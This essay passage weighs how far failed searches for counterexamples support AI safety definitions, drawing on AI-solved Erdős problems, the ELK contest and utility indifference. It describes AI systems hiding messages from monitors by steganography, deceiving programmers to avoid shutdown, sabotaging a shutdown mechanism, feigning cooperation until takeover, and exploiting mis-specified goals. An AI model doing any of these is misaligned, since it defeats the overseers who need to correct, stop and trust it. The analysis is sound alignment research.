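Erdős's unit distance conjecture, from 1946, is a clearer example of misplaced confidence. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points in an equilateral triangle give three such pairs, and adding a fourth point can raise the number to five. He conjectured that for large $n$ the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and the result surprised them.

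Unlike Alpöge's rule, this counterexample could not have been found by chance. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction "intimidating". The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the problem. People who work on distances between points would all have tended to miss the counterexample for that reason, so adding more of them to the search would have helped very little.

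Within weeks of the counterexample becoming public, mathematicians had improved on the model's result. Four of them then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Similarly, nobody found a flaw in OCB2 for years, and then two breaks appeared within months. Confidence in a safety definition should therefore fall when someone breaks a similar one by a new method, even if nobody has yet tried that method on the definition itself.

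AI has also refuted the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, which concerns sending goods through a network when each customer's order has to travel by a single route.

### Conjectures that held

Other old conjectures have turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain points of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. A single point off the line would have refuted it. Computers had located trillions of these points, all on the line, and most mathematicians believed the hypothesis before Alpöge proved it in November 2026. This case is evidence against the view that a long failed search means nothing.

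Here too, mathematicians had evidence beyond the failed search. They had proved close analogues of the Riemann hypothesis in other settings, whereas close relatives of the Jacobian conjecture had turned out to be false. In both cases, the fate of similar claims correctly indicated whether the conjecture was true. Dawid wants this kind of evidence alongside a failed search in physics, but for most safety definitions it is either missing or unfavorable.

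Human review of one very long proof also turned out in 2026 to have been fairly reliable. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages, and few people could claim to have read all of it. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had produced a version that a computer could check. The work exposed errors that reviewers had missed in the published arguments, but most of them were minor and the theorem stands.

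### Why the headlines don't give a rate

Counting AI's refutations and proofs doesn't show how likely a long-standing claim is to be false, because AI doesn't find both equally easily. A refutation can fit into a social media post, while a proof may need thousands of steps. In July 2026 Roytburg reported Buzzard's view that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages. By November it had produced the far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A count made that summer would have been heavily biased towards refutations because AI couldn't yet produce long proofs.

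Suppose that 80 out of 100 old conjectures are true, and an AI system refutes half of the 20 false ones but proves only 5% of the true ones. It has then refuted ten and proved four, and 76 of the 86 still unsettled, or about 88%, are true. Readers who see these results in the newspapers will wrongly conclude that most old conjectures are false.

Lists of wrong guesses such as Lipton's are no better as a sample, since they leave out the correct guesses. The closest thing to a fair sample is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Erdős, because it also includes unsolved problems. Quanta Magazine counts 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. But "solved" covers both proofs and refutations, and the solved problems are presumably easier than the rest.

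The same list shows that some failed searches by AI are weak evidence. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. If the agent would also find a counterexample to a false conjecture only 2.5% of the time, its failure on any of the other 344 multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by only 1.03.

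Some of the problems on the list had already been solved. In January, another team led by DeepMind used Google's Gemini model to go through 700 of them, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and Liam Price had used AI to solve problem 333. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977 paper. A claim can seem to have survived for decades because people have forgotten that it was settled, and a counterexample to a safety definition could likewise go unnoticed in an existing paper.

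Barreto and Price also noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they learned to word their prompts to suggest that the problem was easier than it was. This is an anecdote from two users, but it is easy to act on. Someone who asks an AI model to attack a safety definition should probably not mention that ten experts have already failed.

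### When the wording is wrong

A computer can check a proof only after someone has written the statement in a formal language, and a small slip there can change whether the statement is true. Suppose someone enters the Jacobian conjecture but forgets to require a number system, such as the real or complex numbers, in which adding 1 to itself, however often, never gives 0. The conjecture then also covers an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, with $1 + 1 = 0$, where the one-dimensional rule that sends $x$ to $x + x^2$ is a counterexample. In one dimension the Jacobian determinant is just the derivative, $1 + 2x$, which is 1 everywhere because 2 equals 0. But the rule sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so nothing can reverse it.

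The careless version of the conjecture is therefore false, and it has a one-line counterexample that is irrelevant to Keller's question. A mathematician who found the counterexample would suspect the wording and correct it, as with the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that failed to exclude zero. An AI prover trained to produce any answer that the checker accepts has no incentive to do this. Exploiting the mistake may be the shortest way to an accepted answer, just as a robot's fastest route may go through the vase.

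Mathematicians repaired the statement for these unusual number systems, but the repair later failed, as many patched safety definitions have. In 1995 Kossivi Adjamagbo proposed an extra condition. Roughly, the number of points that a map typically sends to the same spot must not be a multiple of whichever number equals 0. This excludes $x + x^2$, which typically sends two points to the same spot in a system where 2 equals 0. The new version had no known counterexample until July 2026, when Romy Mondello gave one in two dimensions that typically sends three points to the same spot. MathWorld notes that this doesn't settle the two-dimensional conjecture over the complex numbers.

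Real lists of problems contain similar traps. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Someone then had to translate the 353 problems that DeepMind's agent attempted into formal logic, which could have changed their meaning again. Readers of a computer-checked answer still have to ask whether it answers Erdős's question, as the experts did for the Riemann hypothesis.

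When a conjecture fails on a technicality, mathematicians can correct the wording and keep working on the question they meant to ask. A technicality in a safety definition is much more serious, because an optimizer acts on the definition as written. The smashed vase, with all its pieces within 10 cm, is an example of such a technicality.

### Calculation and judgement

A counterexample has to meet the stated condition and violate the intended conclusion. A computer can confirm both for Alpöge's rule by checking that the determinant is −2 and that three points land on the same spot. For the 10 cm rule, a computer can measure where the pieces of the vase ended up, but a person has to decide whether a broken vase counts as a side effect. That decision is easy when the vase is in pieces, but harder when a robot talks its owner into moving the vase out of its way.

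This difference limits how far AI's success in mathematics carries over to safety definitions. A computer can check a thousand polynomial rules within minutes, but people would have to read most of a thousand stories about a safety definition, unless AI judges become much more reliable than the one in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment. So a model that can disprove an 87-year-old conjecture may have a much lower detection probability for safety definitions.

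The safety reviewer's job is easier in one respect. Alpöge's rule works only because hundreds of coefficients cancel exactly, and it would be useless if one of them were slightly off. The vase counterexample doesn't need such precision, because the definition fails no matter how fast or from which side the robot knocks the vase over. Counterexamples to a safety definition may therefore be far more common than counterexamples to a famous conjecture, and so easier for both reviewers and optimizers to find.

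Disputes also last longer when they depend on judgement. Proof checkers confirmed Alpöge's counterexample within about a day, and nobody has had to argue about the arithmetic since. Someone who proposes a safety definition can always reply to a counterexample that the behaviour isn't really dangerous, and the reply will sometimes be right.

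## Alignment proposals under human review

Researchers who propose a way to make AI safe can often test it only by asking other people to find flaws. The Alignment Research Center ran probably the largest organised search of this kind, a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in January and February 2022. Entrants tried to solve a problem in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and may learn to fool the camera.

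Christiano and colleagues split that AI into two parts. The *predictor* predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. The *reporter* reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and says where it is. The *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Entrants had to find a training method that would produce the direct translator even though both reporters give the same answers throughout training.

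Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for an entry. An entry could win without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample published so far, so that the organisers would need a new one to break it. The center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but that nobody won the $50,000.

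The organisers also published counterexamples to every main family of entries, including the winners. The winning proposals had therefore survived the earlier objections, but people later found new ones.

### One proposal and its repairs

Sixteen of the 29 prizewinning entries listed in the results belong to the same family. That family grew out of the observation that if two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is missing in one of them, the human simulator describes both the same way and the direct translator doesn't. So a designer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can also vary its answers by randomly picking one of the situations a viewer would consider possible and describing it.

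The 16 entries therefore rewarded variation only if it was useful. They added a second AI that has to use the reporter's answers to work something out, most often the predictor's internal state, and they rewarded the reporter if its answers helped. Random answers shouldn't help much, as long as the second AI has too little computing power to trace them back to whatever produced them.

The organisers' first counterexample was steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter could say "the diamond is safe" to signal 0 and "the diamond is secure" to signal 1. It could also hide a message in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Twenty such yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers, each of which can serve as a code word. The second AI then learns a lot from answers that tell people nothing true. The organisers thought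 reporters could almost always find such a channel, so an entry with this weakness earned only an honourable mention.

Entrants had two main repairs. They could eliminate differences in phrasing, for instance by allowing only a few fixed answers. They could also require the answers to be consistent, so that a reporter couldn't answer both that a thief came in at noon and that the door stayed shut all day.

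The harder counterexample gets past both repairs. The reporter chooses among complete stories that a viewer would find plausible, and hides its message in the choice. Each story is consistent, so a consistency check doesn't catch this. In an extreme version, the stories differ in details unrelated to the vault, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A designer can exclude irrelevant questions, but if someone may have tampered with the camera, many relevant details are also uncertain, including whether the tampering happened.

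The organisers weren't sure that a reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computing. They called it a substantive extra assumption, and gave these entries prizes because breaking them required it. So the repairs made the proposal harder to break, but whether they made it safer depends on whether the assumption is true, and the contest didn't test that.

### How alike the entries were

The main families covered about 90% of the submissions. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the organisers wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". Two of the 29 listed winners picked at random have about a one in three chance of belonging to the same family.

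Two of the families have only one winning entry each, so the Good-Turing estimate is that about 7% of further winning entries would start a new family. This estimate applies only if the further entries come from the same sort of people. A few people with different training might have added more new families than another hundred similar entrants.

People who look for faults have to imagine what an AI might do, as the entrants did when they proposed solutions, and they draw on much the same ideas. They may vary more than people proposing solutions do. But if 197 proposals mostly repeat a few approaches, we shouldn't treat 197 reviews that find no fault as independent. A blind spot shared by the reviewers would limit the value of their reviews, however many there were.

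Some of the similarity came from the contest itself. Entrants had read the same report and list of counterexamples. According to the rules, better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and the training method would probably have to look inside the model. The organisers also grouped entries by the counterexample that defeats them, which puts quite different ideas together if they fail in the same way. Several submissions did contain ideas new to the organisers. Still, reviewers of a safety definition also start from the same definition and the same known objections.

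Sam Marks's proposal, one of the single-entry families, penalised a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief hides the theft by putting up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond, and uses a faster screen on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so a viewer sees nothing odd. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and no theft on the tenth, although the ninth and tenth were almost the same. The organisers replied that a small change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but changes very little text.

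The contest had one rule that discouraged repetition. When several people submitted a similar idea, the organisers could publish it with a counterexample that later entries also had to address. Anyone organising a review of a safety definition could do the same, so that later reviewers don't spend time on objections others have already made.

### Utility indifference

Far fewer people reviewed utility indifference, a definition meant to stop an AI from resisting shutdown, but its review lasted longer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented it in a forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. In his example, a guard will set off explosives to destroy the AI at the first sign of rebellion. A clever AI would neutralize the guard or the explosives before rebelling. Armstrong wanted an AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off,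 and so has no reason to interfere with them.

In this scheme, the button triggers a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement. $X$ is nearly always 1, which sets off the explosives. If $X$ is 0, nothing happens. The AI's utility function gives every possible world a score, and the AI tries to maximize its expected score. Armstrong's first idea was to raise or lower the scores of all the worlds where $X = 1$ by the same amount, so that their average matched the average of the worlds where $X = 0$.

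Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, pointed out that the AI might learn something that upsets the balance. The table shows Armstrong's example, which has four equally likely worlds. A and B are two different courses of events before the button is pressed.

| World | Original score | First definition | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, explosives fail | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, explosives fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
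| A, explosives work | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, explosives work | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first definition, the AI expects a score of 1 whether or not the explosives work. But if it discovers it is in A, it expects 2 if they fail and 1 if they work, so it has a reason to sabotage them.

Armstrong's repair was to balance the scores separately for each course of events. Let $E$ be a set of worlds with the same history up to $X$, split into $E_1$, where the explosives work, and $E_0$, where they fail. If $U$ is the average score of a set, weighted by probability, a world $\omega$ in $E_1$ gets the new score

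$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

where $u$ is the original utility function. All other worlds keep their old scores. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proves that an AI with these scores makes the same decisions before $X$ however likely the explosives are to work. No further counterexample of Bostrom's kind can exist, because nothing the AI learns before $X$ can separate $E_1$ from $E_0$. (The report twice gives a probability as $p - 1$ where it needs $1 - p$. The slip is harmless, but a careful reviewer would have caught it.)

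Bostrom's objection was the first serious counterexample. Armstrong's post already includes the repair, so Bostrom found the flaw before the post appeared, when very few people could have seen the idea. The post then received 54 comments. One reader suggested that an indifferent AI would buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be blown up if it lost. Since the AI would survive only if it won, and counts being blown up as no worse than surviving, it might value the whole gamble as a win. Armstrong replied that the definition compares only worlds with the same history up to $X$, and by then the ticket has already lost in both worlds. The reader agreed and withdrew the objection.

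Another objection in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* is more serious. An indifferent AI acts as if it were certain that the explosives will fail. Other safeguards, such as a second button or a call to the power station, could still stop it, so it would keep cooperating until it could defeat them all. Armstrong agreed that ignoring the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, "but maybe some". This AI meets the definition and still takes over. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that the AI ignores the explosives.

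Armstrong's report contains a related warning. The definition doesn't adjust worlds where $X$ never happens, and an AI that rewrites its own goals might come to value rebellion more highly in those worlds. Few people seem to have read the report at first, since a later post, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, says that the forum LessWrong had not yet linked to it.

Five years later, in *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) still called the problem wide open. They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only assistants that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job. Nobody had shown that any proposal met all these requirements.

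An AI's reward for shutting down can be too low or too high. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and $c$ points for shutting down if someone does, and the chance of a press is 50%. Deceiving the programmers would cut that chance to 10% but leave time for only 9 points' worth of work, which raises the AI's expected score if $c$ is below 7.75. Alarming them would raise the chance to 90% and also leave time for only 9 points' worth of work, which raises the expected score if $c$ is above 10.25.

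Setting $c$ to 10 removes both incentives. But if the AI then learns something that reduces the value of its work to 5, shutdown becomes the better outcome, and the AI has a reason to misbehave until someone presses the button. Bostrom had found much the same flaw. The repaired version of indifference would correct for the new information. But an AI that plans as if the button did nothing has no reason to repair the button if it breaks or to give its assistants buttons of their own, both of which Soares and colleagues ask for.

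*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the idea to AIs whose goals change, so it remained useful. But its history shows that a short review can miss flaws. One reader found the first flaw almost at once, but the flaws that remained after the proof were of a different kind and came from things the definition never mentioned.

### When to stop looking

Christiano's answer is to keep searching for years. *My research methodology* puts the chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works" at 25–50%, meaning that nobody can think of a plausible way it would fail. People could miss a way for it to fail, so the chance of finding a strategy that really works could be lower.

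Christiano's procedure makes a failed search for counterexamples stronger evidence. When nobody can think of a story in which a strategy fails, the next step is to fill in its details, because such stories are easier to tell about something concrete. A vague proposal can survive because nobody can tell what it would do. If a fully specified algorithm still has no failure story after "some years of trying-and-failing", Christiano would build it and see how it behaves in practice.

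In reply to a comment, Christiano writes that someone who has failed for a while to find a story can go further by asking why such stories seem impossible and trying to write an argument that there can't be any. Such an argument would be much stronger evidence than the failed search. It could still fail as Armstrong's theorem did, by ruling out only the failures that its definitions can describe. Christiano expects experiments to increasingly replace theory as research reaches this stage.

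Yudkowsky cares more about how few assumptions a design needs than about how many attacks it has survived. His 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* explains this with a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file, so the programmer encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. The thief might find the key, so the programmer encrypts that too, and could go on to hide seven keys in seven places. But the seven keys aren't independent obstacles, because a thief who has the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk.

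A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls *security mindset* doesn't store the passwords. The computer keeps only a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The argument for the system's safety then no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file. By this standard, a 10 cm rule with added clauses about broken vases, unstable vases and open doors looks much like the seven keys.

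An argument with fewer assumptions is more likely to hold, even if each assumption is quite safe. If an argument depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 60%, compared with about 86% for three. Yudkowsky suggests writing down each assumption as a plain fact about the world. "The login system keeps out attackers" doesn't count, because it assumes what the argument is supposed to show. Listing the assumptions this way also gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

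Yudkowsky still wants people to look for attacks. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, says that in computer security everyone trying to break a new idea is normal good practice, since most clever ideas turn out to be flawed. It also suggests that few people have the deeper skill and that others find it hard to tell who does. If so, choosing the right reviewers matters far more than adding reviewers. Yudkowsky gives no measurements, but one could test the claim by planting flaws in a design and seeing who finds them.

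Demski also wants few and plausible assumptions, but thinks the way to identify them is to search for counterexamples. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, each counterexample either makes an assumption look less likely or exposes a gap in the argument, which the builder may fill by stating another assumption. A fussy technical objection is then a good sign, because a breaker who could see a more basic problem should have raised that instead.

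Demski proposes counting how many assumptions could fail before the case for safety fails. Suppose the case has three arguments, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption is independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one argument holds is 97%, compared with 81% for a single argument that needs two assumptions. Demski warns that people can easily inflate the count by accepting weak arguments.

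The design that Demski holds up as a model is the quantilizer, which limits how hard an AI optimizes. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, a quantilizer starts from some trusted source of actions, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them. If the trusted source produces a dangerous action with probability $\varepsilon$, the quantilizer does so with probability at most

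$$\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

The bound holds even if every dangerous action is in the top fraction. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $q$ at 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per choice. An optimizer that took the best of ten million actions would almost certainly choose a dangerous one if dangerous actions scored highest.

The bound also makes ordinary testing useful again. If a thousand runs of the trusted source produce no failures, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of the source's actions then has a failure rate below 3%, so reviewers no longer have to think of everything that a powerful search might find. This works only if the tests sample the trusted source, and the risk adds up over many choices. The quantilizer also gives up the best actions.

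John Wentworth wants concepts that hold up however hard an AI optimizes, which he calls "true names". Demski agrees that they would be good to have, but says the idea "sounds like magic" and is too restrictive as a goal. Quantilizers wouldn't qualify because they fail under too much optimization, though they have the advantage that we can tell from the theory how much is too much. To check whether a concept is a true name, people could try to prove that it holds, or they could try to break it, but failing to break it would be only weak evidence that it is sound.

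Kosoy relies on proof. One of Kosoy's proposals, PreDCA, would have an AI work out who created it, infer what that person wanted from what they did before the AI existed, and then pursue that. According to *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022), the most important requirement is that the underlying theory of agents gives common-sense answers when applied to the messy real world. Even if every theorem is correct, reviewers still have to judge whether it does.

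Few people seem to have looked for counterexamples to PreDCA, Kosoy's alignment proposal. It rests on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that a reviewer has to learn first. Soto pointed to only two earlier explanations for a wider audience, a post that Soto found too mathematical and a video that went too quickly over some details. Soto's own summary shows no comments on the Alignment Forum, though Kosoy replied to a short critique that Soto also wrote. If three people have examined such a proposal closely, and each had a 10% chance of finding a given flaw, their failure to find it would favor the flaw's absence by a Bayes factor of less than 1.4. This doesn't settle whether PreDCA is sound, but with so few reviewers, a lack of published counterexamples is hardly evidence that it is.

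### Whether counterexamples count for too much

The researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in a comment that the builder-breaker method discards too much. Turner thinks researchers who treat every possible failure as a proven one end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

Turner's example is an AI that developers first train to imitate people and then reward for approaching diamonds. The breaker objects that the AI may learn to want the reward itself and manipulate whoever gives it. Turner conjectures that when the rewards begin, the AI has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then teach it to value diamonds, and later training would strengthen that value. Turner accepts that this may be wrong, but thinks researchers could test it by looking inside a network. Turner wants them to ask which conditions cause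 the failure, but often sees them conclude instead that simple reinforcement learning can't work.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a definition is unsound, but as Turner points out, it may be weak evidence that a method would fail in practice. Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and a breaker with such a low bar will find stories against nearly every method. Suppose breakers find a story against 99% of the methods that would fail in practice and 90% of those that would work. A story then multiplies the odds that a method would fail by only 1.1, but finding no story multiplies the odds that it would work by ten. Because the low bar makes stories easy to find, finding none is strong evidence that a method would work, provided the breakers do catch nearly all the bad methods.

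Demski replied that the builder can answer an objection with an experiment. If people forget this and treat every objection as fatal, Demski would blame how they use the method. Turner largely agreed and said the complaint was about the method as people usually practise it.

Demski and Turner still disagree about what an experiment could settle. Demski finds Turner's conjecture reasonable for small networks, but suspects that a large enough one would contain, by chance, parts that already model its training. Turner thinks this argument proves too much, since it would apply to any training objective. Demski had already suggested that developers will have to train on what happens inside a network as well as on what it does. Tests on today's systems may not resolve the dispute, because Demski doubts that they reveal much about far more capable ones.
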